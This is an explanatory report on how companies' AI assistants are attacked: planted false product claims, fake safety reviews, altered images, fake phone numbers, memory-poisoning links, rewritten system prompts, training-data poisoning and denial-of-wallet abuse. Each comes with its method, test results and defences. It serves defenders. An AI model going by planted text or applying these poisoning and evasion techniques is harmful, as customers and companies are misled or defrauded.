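A planted passage can mislead the assistant with a false statement, without giving it any instructions. Suppose a shopper wants the cheaper of two suitable products, and the seller's description falsely says that the cheaper one has been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one. A helpful assistant would then recommend the more expensive product.

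Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested such statements on shopping agents that use AP2, a Google protocol for purchases made by AI agents. Seventeen Google models switched to the more expensive product in 23% to 73% of trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 41%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 1%. Claude Opus 5 typically checked availability with the merchant, suggested a third option or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand.

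A model that resists planted instructions may still act on planted false statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an explicit instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios, but acted on a false statement serving the same purpose in 9 of 32. The scenarios differed, so the comparison suggests only which attack works more often, not by how much. Across 27 models from six organisations, false statements of this kind succeeded 72% of the time.

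The researchers then tried the same approach on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted a false statement into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials and recommended the cheaper product. When they put the same statement on an ordinary web page and had the assistant fetch the page, it followed the statement in all 12 trials. A control page without the statement never changed the recommendation, and a reference code on the page let the researchers confirm that the assistant had read it.

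Other wordings succeeded in 7 to 12 out of 12 trials. The premium version of the assistant followed the strongest wording in 11 of 13 trials. In one of the two exceptions, it correctly identified the sentence as a test for indirect prompt injection, but it didn't do so consistently for the same page.

The samples are small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between pasted and fetched text is hard to explain by chance. Louck and colleagues conclude that the product's filter screens what users supply and misses what the assistant retrieves. A company therefore cannot test whether its assistant resists planted text by pasting suspicious sentences into the chat. The tester has to put them on a page or in a document and let the assistant retrieve them.

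Ordinary checks in code can also detect less here than in the Instagram attacks. In the tests, comparing the basket with the displayed listing revealed when a false statement had changed the price or added an item. But when the statement only changed which of two displayed products the assistant chose, the basket still matched the listing, and the researchers' structural checks rejected none of the 68 baskets that the attack had corrupted in this way.

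### False safety warnings, and why filters miss them

False warnings about danger can be especially effective because developers train models to keep people from harm. Zendel and colleagues wrote fake customer reviews that looked ordinary but warned of invented hazards, such as a lapsed certification. Each review also recommended a fictitious company as the safer choice. The researchers asked 50 questions about each of ten kinds of travel service. In the main tests, a quarter of the reviews on the page were fake.

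The false warnings led four models to recommend the attacker's company 60% of the time. Accusations of unethical conduct in the same position did so only 8% of the time, about the same as reviews that simply praised the company (7%). The models usually reached their recommendation by ruling out the genuine companies as unsafe, which left the attacker's as the obvious choice.

An attacker may need only a few fake reviews. On a page of 120 reviews, four fake ones succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 78% for 32 fake ones, although this test covered only one type of service and two models. Fake upvotes made little difference. The researchers also put a page online and had four browser agents read it in 20 trials each. Microsoft Edge's Copilot and Brave's assistant chose the attacker's company every time, Perplexity's Comet chose it in 60% of trials, and OpenAI's Codex browser chose it in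 20%.

Many companies screen incoming text with a prompt-injection detector, a program that looks for passages resembling commands to a model. Zendel and colleagues tested two of them. ProtectAI's detector let through all of the false warnings and 54% of the reviews containing instructions, while Lakera Guard let through 78% of the false warnings and 16% of the reviews containing instructions. Multiplying Lakera Guard's shares by the success rates without a filter gives an estimated success rate of 47% for false warnings and 11% for planted instructions.

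A stricter version of the same filter would not solve the problem, because an honest review from a customer who found that a tour operator's certification had lapsed could match the fake one word for word. Telling them apart requires facts outside the text, such as whether the certification lapsed and whether the reviewer was ever a customer. Review platforms faced this problem years ago and began to examine the accounts behind reviews, including when they posted and what else they reviewed.

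Zendel and colleagues applied part of that approach to the assistant. They added an instruction to its system prompt to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it or if the accounts making it looked suspiciously alike. The model could mention the claim but had to find independent support before ruling a company out. In tests on three models, the attack's success rate fell from 68% to 4%.

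This is a large effect for a paragraph of text, but the attackers in the test didn't adapt to the rule. Someone who knew the rule could post the same false warning from more accounts and vary the wording. The rule could also delay action on a true warning that only one customer has posted. That delay may be acceptable if the assistant still reports the warning, as it did in 98% of the protected answers, because the customer can then decide whether to take the risk.

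### Altered product images

Altered pictures can also fool assistants that process images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) made small changes to pictures so that models perceived something different from what people saw. These models first convert a picture into an embedding, much as a retriever does with text. The researchers used publicly available image models to adjust a picture until its embedding resembled that of another picture. They usually changed each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. The altered pictures often fooled commercial models too, although the researchers had no access to those models' inner workings.

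In one example, six models all recommended a $440 Casio G-Shock over a $50 watch. The researchers then altered the picture of the cheap watch to be more like that of a $10,000 Rolex, and all six switched to the cheap watch. The researchers also altered the picture of a rival product, an Apple Watch, to resemble a toy watch made of candy, and most of the models stopped recommending it.

They also tested ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, on a screenshot of Amazon search results for smart watches. They had replaced one product's picture with a picture of a candy watch altered to resemble an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended that product and described it as "more premium" than its competitors.

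These product tests are individual examples, so they do not give a success rate. Zhang and colleagues did measure success rates for altered photographs of public figures, and four models named the attacker's chosen person in 22% to 54% of cases. The method works less well on pictures with prominent text, such as packaging, because models read the words. Attentive people may also notice the changes in high-resolution images.

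Marketplaces where sellers upload their own pictures are the most exposed, and text filters cannot protect them. Longer answers sometimes reveal the trick. Grok recommended a worn-out, unbranded pair of shoes over new ones but called the worn pair Air Jordans, which a customer looking at the picture might question. If the assistant must state the brand and model of what it recommends, the customer and the company's software can both check them against the listing.

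### Fake company phone numbers

Fraudsters can also harm a company by planting text that reaches public assistants it doesn't control, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. In September 2026, the security company Vigilance Security described a campaign it calls Dark Sourcery. According to ilsoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot*, the attackers published false support numbers, email addresses and login pages for at least 374 companies, including Delta Air Lines, Lufthansa and Bank of America.

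The attackers spread the same details across many places to make them look well supported. Ariel Simon, Vigilance Security's vice-president of research, told the news site Dark Reading that they used trusted sites, such as those of universities and public institutions, as well as forums, social networks and reviews. A customer who asks an assistant for an airline's number may then receive the fraudster's number without seeing the page it came from.

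The researchers rang some of the numbers, according to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*. The people who answered offered help with a flight booking or bank account, and the conversation could then turn to payment card details. The researchers found tens of thousands of pages with false contact details, login links or supposed software updates. Nobody knows how many people fell for them. The figure of 374 companies is Vigilance Security's own count of the brands involved and does not measure how often assistants gave out a false number.

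An earlier case makes the basic claim more credible. In December 2025, the security company Aurascape reported that attackers had planted false airline phone numbers on compromised websites, including government and university sites. It found that one assistant, when asked for the official Emirates reservations number, gave a fraudulent one and called it official, and that Google's AI Overview did much the same.

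Fake shops reach customers by a similar route. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reported in June that the scam-checking service Ask Silver had found them in ChatGPT's answers. The company Podqi later tested three assistants by asking where to buy products from 151 brands. According to Landymore's *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (2026), risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. More than half of the answers that showed a risky site recommended it, and only 9% warned the shopper away. Smaller brands were the most likely to be affected. The test did not establish how many of these sites had been designed to influence assistants, as opposed to ranking well in an ordinary search.

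A company cannot correct every false page, but it can regularly ask the main public assistants for its phone number, login page and shop address, and report wrong answers. It should also ask its own assistant the same questions. If that assistant searches the web for contact details, it could repeat a fraudster's number in the company's name. The company can avoid this risk by having the assistant take contact details from a fixed, approved list instead.

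### Where optimisation ends and tampering begins

Companies have written pages for search engines for decades, and many now write them for assistants too, a practice often called generative engine optimisation. Like an attack, it depends on the assistant retrieving the page and the model using its content. A bottle maker makes both easier by putting customers' common questions on its product page, with a short answer under each.

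People who do this work can fairly argue that customers benefit when accurate information is easy to find. Sellers have always praised their own products, and nobody expects them to promote a rival. On this view, developers are responsible for how much weight their models give to a seller's claims. Some of the sentences Louck and colleagues planted would look normal in a brochure, such as a claim that the more expensive product met or exceeded every specification the customer requested. If Claude Opus 5 can treat a claim about stock with caution, other developers could presumably train their models to do the same.

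The opposing argument is that an assistant removes the clues that help people discount advertising. Landymore notes that chatbot responses sound definitive but reveal little about how they were produced. A BBC journalist showed the effect by getting ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion, a claim he had invented. Someone reading that claim on a web page could at least see who had published it, but in an assistant's reply it can look like the result of independent research.

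Instructions addressed to the model are clearly tampering, because a customer who asks for advice has not agreed to let a seller direct the assistant. The same objection applies to "Summarize with AI" buttons that carry a hidden request to favour a company in future, which the next section covers. Zendel and colleagues cite a 2026 crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses in which Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions on about 11,700 pages. About 70% of the instructions were hidden in parts of the page that only software reads. Honest shops also use invisible labels to give search engines their prices and stock levels, so whether hidden text is wrong depends on its purpose.

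Planting text that lies about the facts or who wrote it is also tampering, even if the text contains no instruction. A competitor who poses as a frightened customer deceives human readers as well as the assistant, and fake reviews were a form of fraud long before language models existed.

True but one-sided text is harder to judge. In the travel tests, reviews that only praised the attacker's company had little effect, but invented comparisons with specific details succeeded at least 73% of the time on five of six models. An honest seller who publishes real comparisons might gain a similar advantage, and the wording alone would not show which comparisons were real. Banning persuasive detail would punish honest sellers along with dishonest ones. It makes more sense to ask whether the claims are true, whether readers can tell who made them, and whether the author had permission to write there.

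A company that runs an assistant can also avoid much of this argument by deciding which sources the assistant should rely on for each kind of fact. For example, the assistant can use the company's own stock records to determine whether a product has been retired, even if a seller's description says otherwise, and still use reviews to learn what customers think of the product.

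## Altering saved memory, system prompts and training data

A planted review affects an assistant only when a customer's question leads to it, and the company can stop the attack by deleting the review. An attacker can do more lasting harm by changing something the assistant relies on in many conversations: the facts it saves about a user, its system prompt or the model itself. A poisoned memory usually affects one person, while a rewritten system prompt affects every customer. Poisoned training data may affect everyone who uses the model, but the attacker has to wait for a developer to train on it, and much of the effect may fade before the model reaches customers.

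### A link that plants a memory

Many assistants save facts between conversations, such as a customer's shoe size or a manager's preference for short summaries. The software stores these facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the context of later conversations. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false fact or an instruction in this store. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) explains that the model receives stored memories as trusted context, so the planted text keeps working for as long as it stays in the store.

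In February 2026, Microsoft described how ordinary businesses were doing this with "Summarize with AI" buttons. Most major assistants accept links that contain a ready-written request, and the buttons use this feature as follows:

1. A company adds the button to a blog post. The link behind it asks an assistant to summarise the post and also to remember the company as a trusted source.
2. A reader clicks the button. The reader's own assistant opens with the whole request filled in and runs it automatically.
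3. The request arrives under the user role, as if the reader had typed it. Users may set their own preferences, so the model has little reason to refuse.
4. The assistant writes the summary and saves the second part of the request as a memory.
5. Weeks later, the reader asks for a recommendation. The software adds the memory to the context, and the assistant favours the company.

Correct role labels do not help here because the instructions are in the user's message, even though the user did not write them. Attackers can also hide such instructions in documents, emails and web pages, or persuade people to paste them into the chat.

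Microsoft's researchers reviewed 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. Some prompts contained a whole sales pitch for the assistant to save. Free tools generate the buttons, and the toolmakers advertise them as a way to become more visible in AI answers.

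These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether anyone bought something different as a result. Its example of a finance director who commits millions to the wrong supplier is fictional. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. However, the count would miss buttons that nobody shared by email.

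A company can also engage in this practice unknowingly. Website plugins now add the buttons, so a marketing team or web agency could install one without understanding what it does. The company's own site is worth checking for these buttons.

### From a saved memory to a changed answer

A planted memory changes an answer only if the assistant saves it, retrieves it in a later conversation and then uses it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested all three stages with documents, web pages and code repositories designed to plant an invented fact about the user. GPT-5.5 saved the fact in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, in up to 95%. These figures are the highest rates for saving alone, so they do not show how many later answers would change.

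Later stages can weaken the attack considerably. *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark published in November 2026, tested poisoning in memory systems that held long histories of ordinary conversation. The attacks still worked, but less well, because the planted memories had to compete with genuine ones for retrieval. A test on a new account with an empty memory may therefore exaggerate the danger to a long-standing customer. In three of the memory systems, poisoning also made the assistant worse at recalling genuine facts, and a customer might notice this before the attack itself.

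Some earlier research assumed conditions that a company can easily prevent. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one attack through web pages worked only if the assistant stored the same text hundreds of times. Software that removes duplicates would stop this attack.

The harm spreads further if users share an assistant's memory. *MEMORY Wins All* describes DrunkAgent, an attack on a recommendation system in which each product has its own agent. A seller uploads a product description containing instructions that make the agent save a promotional phrase in its memory, which then promotes the product in later recommendations. A company would take a similar risk if its support assistant saved lessons from one customer's conversation and used them with other customers.

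### What protects saved memory

The victim may notice that the assistant keeps recommending the same supplier or citing the same website. The company is less likely to notice, because each conversation can look normal on its own. Copilot users can view their saved memories, delete them or turn the feature off, and any company whose assistant has a memory should offer the same controls. But few people will check their saved memories unless they already suspect something.

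Controlling what enters the memory is safer. The software can show the user each proposed memory and ask before saving it, at least when the conversation began from a link or the assistant has read outside material. It should also store the date and source of each memory, so that staff can find and delete everything that came from a particular page.

Many customer assistants do not need to save free text. A shop can give its assistant a few fixed fields to save, such as size, language and preferred delivery method, and reject everything else. An attacker can still save a wrong shoe size, but cannot save an instruction to favour a brand.

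This protection makes the assistant less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories aggressively improves performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. A shop's chatbot loses little by saving fewer memories, but a staff assistant that works on projects for weeks may need a broader memory and more frequent reviews.

An owner can test the controls by putting a harmless invented fact on a web page, along with a request to remember it. The owner has the assistant summarise the page, then asks about the fact in a new conversation. If the answer includes the fact, a stranger's web page can write to the assistant's memory.

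### How an outsider reached McKinsey's system prompts

An attacker who can rewrite the system prompt does not have to trick the model into disobeying the company. The model is trained to follow system prompts, so it tends to follow the attacker's version, as it does with forged system messages.

CodeWall showed how an outsider might get that far when it directed an automated agent at Lilli, the assistant McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees, in February 2026. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where Lilli's software accepted requests, and that 22 of them did not require a login.

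One of the open endpoints saved users' searches in a database. Its programmers had protected the search text against SQL injection in the usual way. But each request also contained field names, the labels for each piece of data, and the software pasted these directly into the database command. Error messages repeated the field names, which helped the agent work out how the command was built. After 15 attempts, the database began to return real data. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the agent took two hours and used $20 worth of tokens.

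Lilli's system prompts were in the same database. CodeWall found 95 configurations of prompts and models. It says an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with a single database command, without releasing new software. The attacker could have used the changed prompts to slant the advice consultants received or to tell Lilli to put confidential information in its replies. CodeWall says it limited its testing to confirming the flaws.

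McKinsey told The Stack that it fixed the problem within hours and that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data.

CodeWall described what its agent could reach, while McKinsey described what its investigators found someone had accessed, so both statements may be true, as the security analyst Edward Kiledjian points out in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026). He considers the flaw credible but notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other evidence of how far the agent's access extended. CodeWall also sells security testing, which gives it a reason to dramatize the case. Price says McKinsey's team read and amended the article before publication, which would have given McKinsey a chance to correct the claim about the prompts.

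### Was it an AI weakness?

Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, argued that this "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core". Missing logins and SQL injection are old problems, and they would have exposed the database even without a language model connected to it. According to DHInsights, the AI testing company Promptfoo similarly called it a conventional failure that reached further than usual because Lilli kept its prompts, reference material, settings and user histories in the same place.

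Rai also thought the writable prompts made the flaw more serious, because an attacker could have silently changed how Lilli answered every employee. CodeWall emphasises this danger too, so the two sides disagree more about terminology than about the facts.

As with the Instagram attacks, the label matters if it leads a company to fix the wrong thing. A login requirement and a safely written database command would have kept the agent out, but a more resistant model would not have. A company should also assume that someone will eventually break into one of its databases, and set up its prompts so that a break-in alone cannot change what the assistant does.

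### An insider's change to Grok

Someone with legitimate access may be able to alter a system prompt without breaking in. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began raising the subject of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after an unauthorised edit to its system prompt. Newsday (2025) reports that it did so when people asked about a streaming service, video games and baseball. xAI said that an employee had made the change at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May.

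The change was easy to notice because it was clumsy. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true and received an answer about South Africa. A chatbot's answers normally vary, but Grok's replies kept making nearly identical points. Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and made it appear more often than intended. An instruction to slightly favour one supplier only in answers about purchases could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

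xAI already had a review process, which the employee had circumvented. In February 2025 the company had blamed another employee for an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that person had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. Two such changes in about three months suggest that staff were expected to follow the review process but could technically bypass it. xAI is the only source for its account of who made the changes and how.

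The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and prevent employees from changing them without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it also promised to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Outsiders can comment on changes to the published prompts, but they cannot confirm from the text alone that Grok is using them. For other companies, a technical block on unreviewed changes is more useful than publishing prompts.

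### Signed prompts and separate write access

CodeWall writes that prompts rarely have access controls, version histories or checks for tampering, and that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian considers the second claim too absolute, because some companies log changes to their databases and would see the edit. Still, a log only helps someone investigate afterwards. A company can also prevent an altered prompt from running:

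1. Staff keep every version of the prompt in a system that records who changed it and when. A second person has to approve each change.
2. After approval, a separate signing service uses a secret key to create a digital signature from the prompt's text and version number. Changing even one character makes the signature invalid.
3. The assistant's software checks the signature and version number whenever it loads the prompt. If either is wrong, it alerts staff and uses the last approved version.
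4. The account that runs the chat can read prompts but cannot change them, and it has no access to the secret key.

An intruder like CodeWall's agent could still damage the stored text, but could not create a valid signature for a new prompt. The version number prevents the intruder from restoring an old, weaker prompt that the company once signed. No employee could approve a change alone. The scheme fails if an attacker controls the signing service or can rewrite the software that checks signatures, so few people should have access to either.

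The signature should also cover the model choice, tool descriptions and any other settings that affect replies. Otherwise an attacker could switch the assistant to a weaker model without changing the prompt.

A small company that uses a website plugin usually cannot set this up, but it can restrict the login to the few people who need it, require a second proof of identity and ask the supplier whether the dashboard records changes. It can also keep its own copy of the approved prompt and regularly compare it with the live one.

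### How training data can slant answers

Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It can happen at any stage of training. Developers usually first pretrain a model to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Some companies that deploy a model fine-tune it again on their own material.

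In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) showed how to make a model give slanted answers about one topic. They collected ordinary questions about the topic and had a model answer them with an added instruction to be subtly negative. They then deleted the instruction and kept each question and its slanted answer as a training example. The examples don't mention the attacker's aim. A model trained on them learns to answer as if the instruction were still there, but only when the topic comes up.

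The researchers planted such examples among the 52,000 they used to fine-tune Alpaca, an early open chatbot. Planting 52 examples, or 0.1% of the data, raised the share of negative answers about Joe Biden from 0% to 40%. With 520 examples, negative answers about the company OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%, and those about abortion rose from 10% to 32%. Yan and colleagues suggest that opinions about OpenAI were easier to change because the company was fairly new and the model had been trained on less text about it, which would make young brands easier to slander in this way than famous ones.

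The poisoned models did about as well as normal ones on general questions, so an ordinary quality test would have missed the change. Telling the models to avoid bias when they answered barely helped. Using another model to rate the training examples and removing the low-rated ones before training worked much better, because the slanted answers often fit their questions badly.

An attacker can also use this method for advertising. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced AutoPoison, which uses a language model to write answers that mention a chosen brand, and tested it with McDonald's. When these answers made up 1% to 10% of the fine-tuning data, models mentioned the brand in unrelated replies, including ideas for a dinner party. The text remained fluent, and larger models were more susceptible. An invented brand had the strongest effect of those compared. Another version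 taught the model to refuse harmless questions with plausible excuses, which could make a company's assistant useless without an obvious fault.

Both studies used models that are now very old, so their numbers are out of date. Even in the AutoPoison tests, a newer model was less affected when the share of planted examples was small. But the method of pairing innocent questions with slanted answers does not depend on a particular model.

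### Does it take only 250 documents?

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether attackers need to plant more documents in a larger model's training data to corrupt it. Developers train larger models on more clean text, which could dilute the planted documents. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

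The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A company therefore cannot rely on adding clean examples to dilute poisoned ones.

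The 250-document result does not show that 250 web pages could turn a commercial model against a brand. The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during pretraining, and a consistent slant may need more documents. Their models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and the pretrained models did not go through the further training that developers do before release. In a separate test, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a planted behaviour.

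In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used a simulation, without posting on live sites, to estimate how often a planted web comment would reach a model's training data. Of the web pages they checked, 3.4% had comment sections. Text extraction preserved 72% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13% that a randomly chosen page would carry a planted comment into the training data.

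At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 random pages to get 250 into the training data. An attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would need only about 6,300. Both estimates depend on one openly published set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

Graf and colleagues then trained small models on comments that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often a model found a favourable sentence about the attacker's brand more likely than the same sentence about the rival. A score of 50% means no preference. These are the averages for three pairs of brands when planted text made up 0.1% of the training data:

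| Parameters | Pretrained, clean | Pretrained, poisoned | After clean fine-tuning, clean | After clean fine-tuning, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55% | 74% | 57% | 64% |
| 260 million | 53% | 73% | 55% | 60% |
| 1.3 billion | 53% | 72% | 51% | 54% |

Poisoning strongly affected the pretrained models, but fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the slant, especially in the largest model. Customers normally talk to fine-tuned models, so this result is reassuring for companies worried about smears in web comments.

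Other planted behaviour survives later training better. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted pretraining documents that presented a harmful action as the normal response to an ordinary-looking piece of text, then trained the models into agents with clean data. When this trigger text appeared, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test requests. Without the trigger it almost never did, and it performed as well as a clean model on standard tests. The effect grew with model size, whereas the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' study faded more in larger models.

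Perhaps the clean training corrected broad opinions but left the specific trigger's association in place because it contained nothing about that trigger. The studies also measured different things, and counting a request as a success if any of 32 attempts works gives a much higher rate than testing each request once. Neither study shows how a leading commercial model would behave, but both suggest that a narrow planted rule is a greater risk to a company than a general dislike of its brand.

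### Fine-tuned and downloaded models

Most companies rent a model and have to rely on its developer to keep the pretraining data clean. Companies that fine-tune or download a model take on more of the risk, because a small number of bad examples can then have a large effect and there may be nobody else checking for them.

Fine-tuning examples may come from public datasets, contractors or saved customer conversations. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examines how wanting to do well on benchmarks can encourage developers to use poisoned data. The study also tested preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. When 10% of the pairs favoured a negative view of AI, models learned the preference but only partly carried it over to new answers. This matters for companies that train on customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, although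 10% is a large share for an outsider to control.

An attacker may poison a model before a company downloads it. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a malicious supplier who uses standard fine-tuning methods to make a model give biased answers on a chosen topic. Attackers can also share malicious adapters, small files that change a model's behaviour without replacing the model. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites research showing that such an adapter can keep its hidden behaviour after someone combines it with harmless ones.

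Programs that scan models for planted behaviour have improved, but they detect some attacks better than others. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 models that had been trained to give a fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

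A bias about a brand has no fixed trigger phrase, because customers can raise the subject in many ways. The first step of Microsoft's method is to let the model write freely and look for traces of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this step on a model with a hidden behaviour linked to Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples was related to it. Another scanner, tested in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), correctly labelled four of five altered models as backdoored. It marked the fifth as suspicious, but it also marked all 17 clean models as suspicious, so a buyer could not use that warning to tell altered models from clean ones.

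### Records and checks for training data

A company should record where each dataset, model and adapter came from, which version it uses and who approved it. It should also store each file's hash, a short code that is calculated from the file's contents and changes if they do. Comparing this hash with the publisher's shows whether someone altered the file after publication, but not whether the original was clean. The records are especially useful when a supplier reports a problem, because staff can see at once which assistants are affected.

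Reading a random sample of the training examples is a weak check. If 52 of 52,000 examples are poisoned, as in the Biden test, someone who reads 500 at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of them. Searching for examples that mention the company, its products or its rivals, and reading those closely, works better. Staff can also look for brands and web links in answers to questions on other subjects, which would reveal an attack like AutoPoison. Filtering by automatic quality ratings can remove more of the poisoned examples.

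Any visitor can write in customer conversations, so the company should not train on them automatically. It should also limit how many examples can come from one account, because the number of planted examples has been found to matter more than their share of the training data.

After fine-tuning, staff can ask both the original and the new model the same questions about the company and its competitors and compare the answers. The questions should cover topics an attacker would care about, such as safety, price and refunds, and each should be worded several ways. If only the new model's answers are slanted, the fine-tuning data is the likely cause. If the company kept a copy of the original model, it can switch back to it while it investigates, then remove the bad examples and train again.

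## Running up the company's AI bill

An attacker can cost a company money by making its assistant process far more tokens than usual, even if the assistant answers every customer correctly. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls this "unbounded consumption". *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches it to older attacks that exhaust a web service's resources or its owner's budget.

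### What a request costs

A company can estimate its bill with this formula:

requests × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Input tokens are those in the model's context, and output tokens are those it generates, usually including any reasoning before the reply. An output token normally costs several times as much as an input token.

In this invented example, a developer charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens:

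| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost of one request | Cost of 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 3,000 | 500 | 1.1 cents | $110 |
| Very long request | 100,000 | 8,000 | 28 cents | $2,800 |

Both rows have the same number of requests, so a dashboard that counts only requests would look normal while the bill rose 25-fold.

The cost of a conversation grows faster than its length because the software resends the history with each message. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the first request contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the twentieth 20,000. Together, the 20 requests contain 210,000 input tokens, although the conversation is only 20,000 tokens long. After 40 turns, the total would be 820,000, almost four times as many.

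Caching makes this repetition cheaper. The developer stores the model's work on the beginning of a request and reuses it, usually at a lower price, when the next request begins with the same text. In the invented example, if cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 20-turn conversation has 20,000 new tokens at full price and 190,000 repeated ones at the lower price, so its input costs about 8 cents instead of 42. Caching does not make output cheaper, and an attacker can avoid the discount by filling each request with new text. A company can also lose the discount by accident, for example if its software puts the current time at the top of the system prompt.

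### Free computing from a support chatbot

The mildest abuse comes from people who use a support chatbot as a free general-purpose model. Viral claims about free coding help from restaurant chatbots are unreliable, but *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (CIO.com, 2026) reproduced examples in which Amazon's chatbot wrote a short program and gave a recipe for spaghetti bolognese.

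In the same article, Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, estimates that a question about an order takes 200 to 300 tokens and a programming request more than 2,000. Kale concludes that the programming request costs about ten times as much, and that the company would use up a serious share of its budget if 5% of conversations were like this.

The real difference is probably smaller, because every request also includes the system prompt and other context. If Kale's figures are for the replies and each request has the 3,000 input tokens of the invented example, an ordinary 250-token answer costs 0.85 cents and a 2,000-token program costs 2.6 cents, about three times as much. If 500 out of 10,000 requests were for programs, they would cost only $13, about 14% of the bill.

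Others quoted in the article also doubt that the problem is large. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asks why anyone would bother when ChatGPT has free accounts, and Nader Henein of Gartner points out that many large organisations have flat-rate contracts or run their own models. Kale replies that free accounts have usage limits, while many company chatbots have none. This difference matters most when someone automates the abuse, since a program can pass other people's requests to the chatbot all day.

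*This problem might not need a solution* (2026) suggests that a company may do best to ignore free-riders and focus on its customers. This is sensible if the cost is small, which the company has to measure first. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, warns in the CIO.com article that free-riding slowly raises the cost per conversation, so an alarm for sudden spikes may miss it.

A rule against unrelated tasks is a cheap first defence, and it worked against ordinary coding requests in the tests by Kaya and colleagues. A second model can check whether each question is relevant to the chatbot's job, but it adds token costs and may delay the answer. Running both models at the same time reduces the delay.

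### Deliberate denial of wallet

In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker uses a company's chatbot only to make the company pay for the answers. The attacker can use a program to open many chats at once, paste in long texts and ask for long replies.

At the invented prices, an attacker would need to send about 91,000 ordinary questions to cost the company $1,000, but only about 3,600 very long requests. Attackers therefore have good reason to make each request as expensive as possible. If a chatbot accepts the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking it, an attacker may be able to attach a long fake history to a single message.

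The blog post *Let's burn some tokens* argues that most companies with public chatbots have no budget alerts, per-user spending limits or automatic cut-off, though this is the blogger's impression rather than a survey finding. The post also points out that an attacker can look exactly like a genuine user, so a company might mistake an attack for a busy week. The largest bills on public record come from stolen credentials, which may mean that attacks through the chat window are rare or that companies seldom recognise them.

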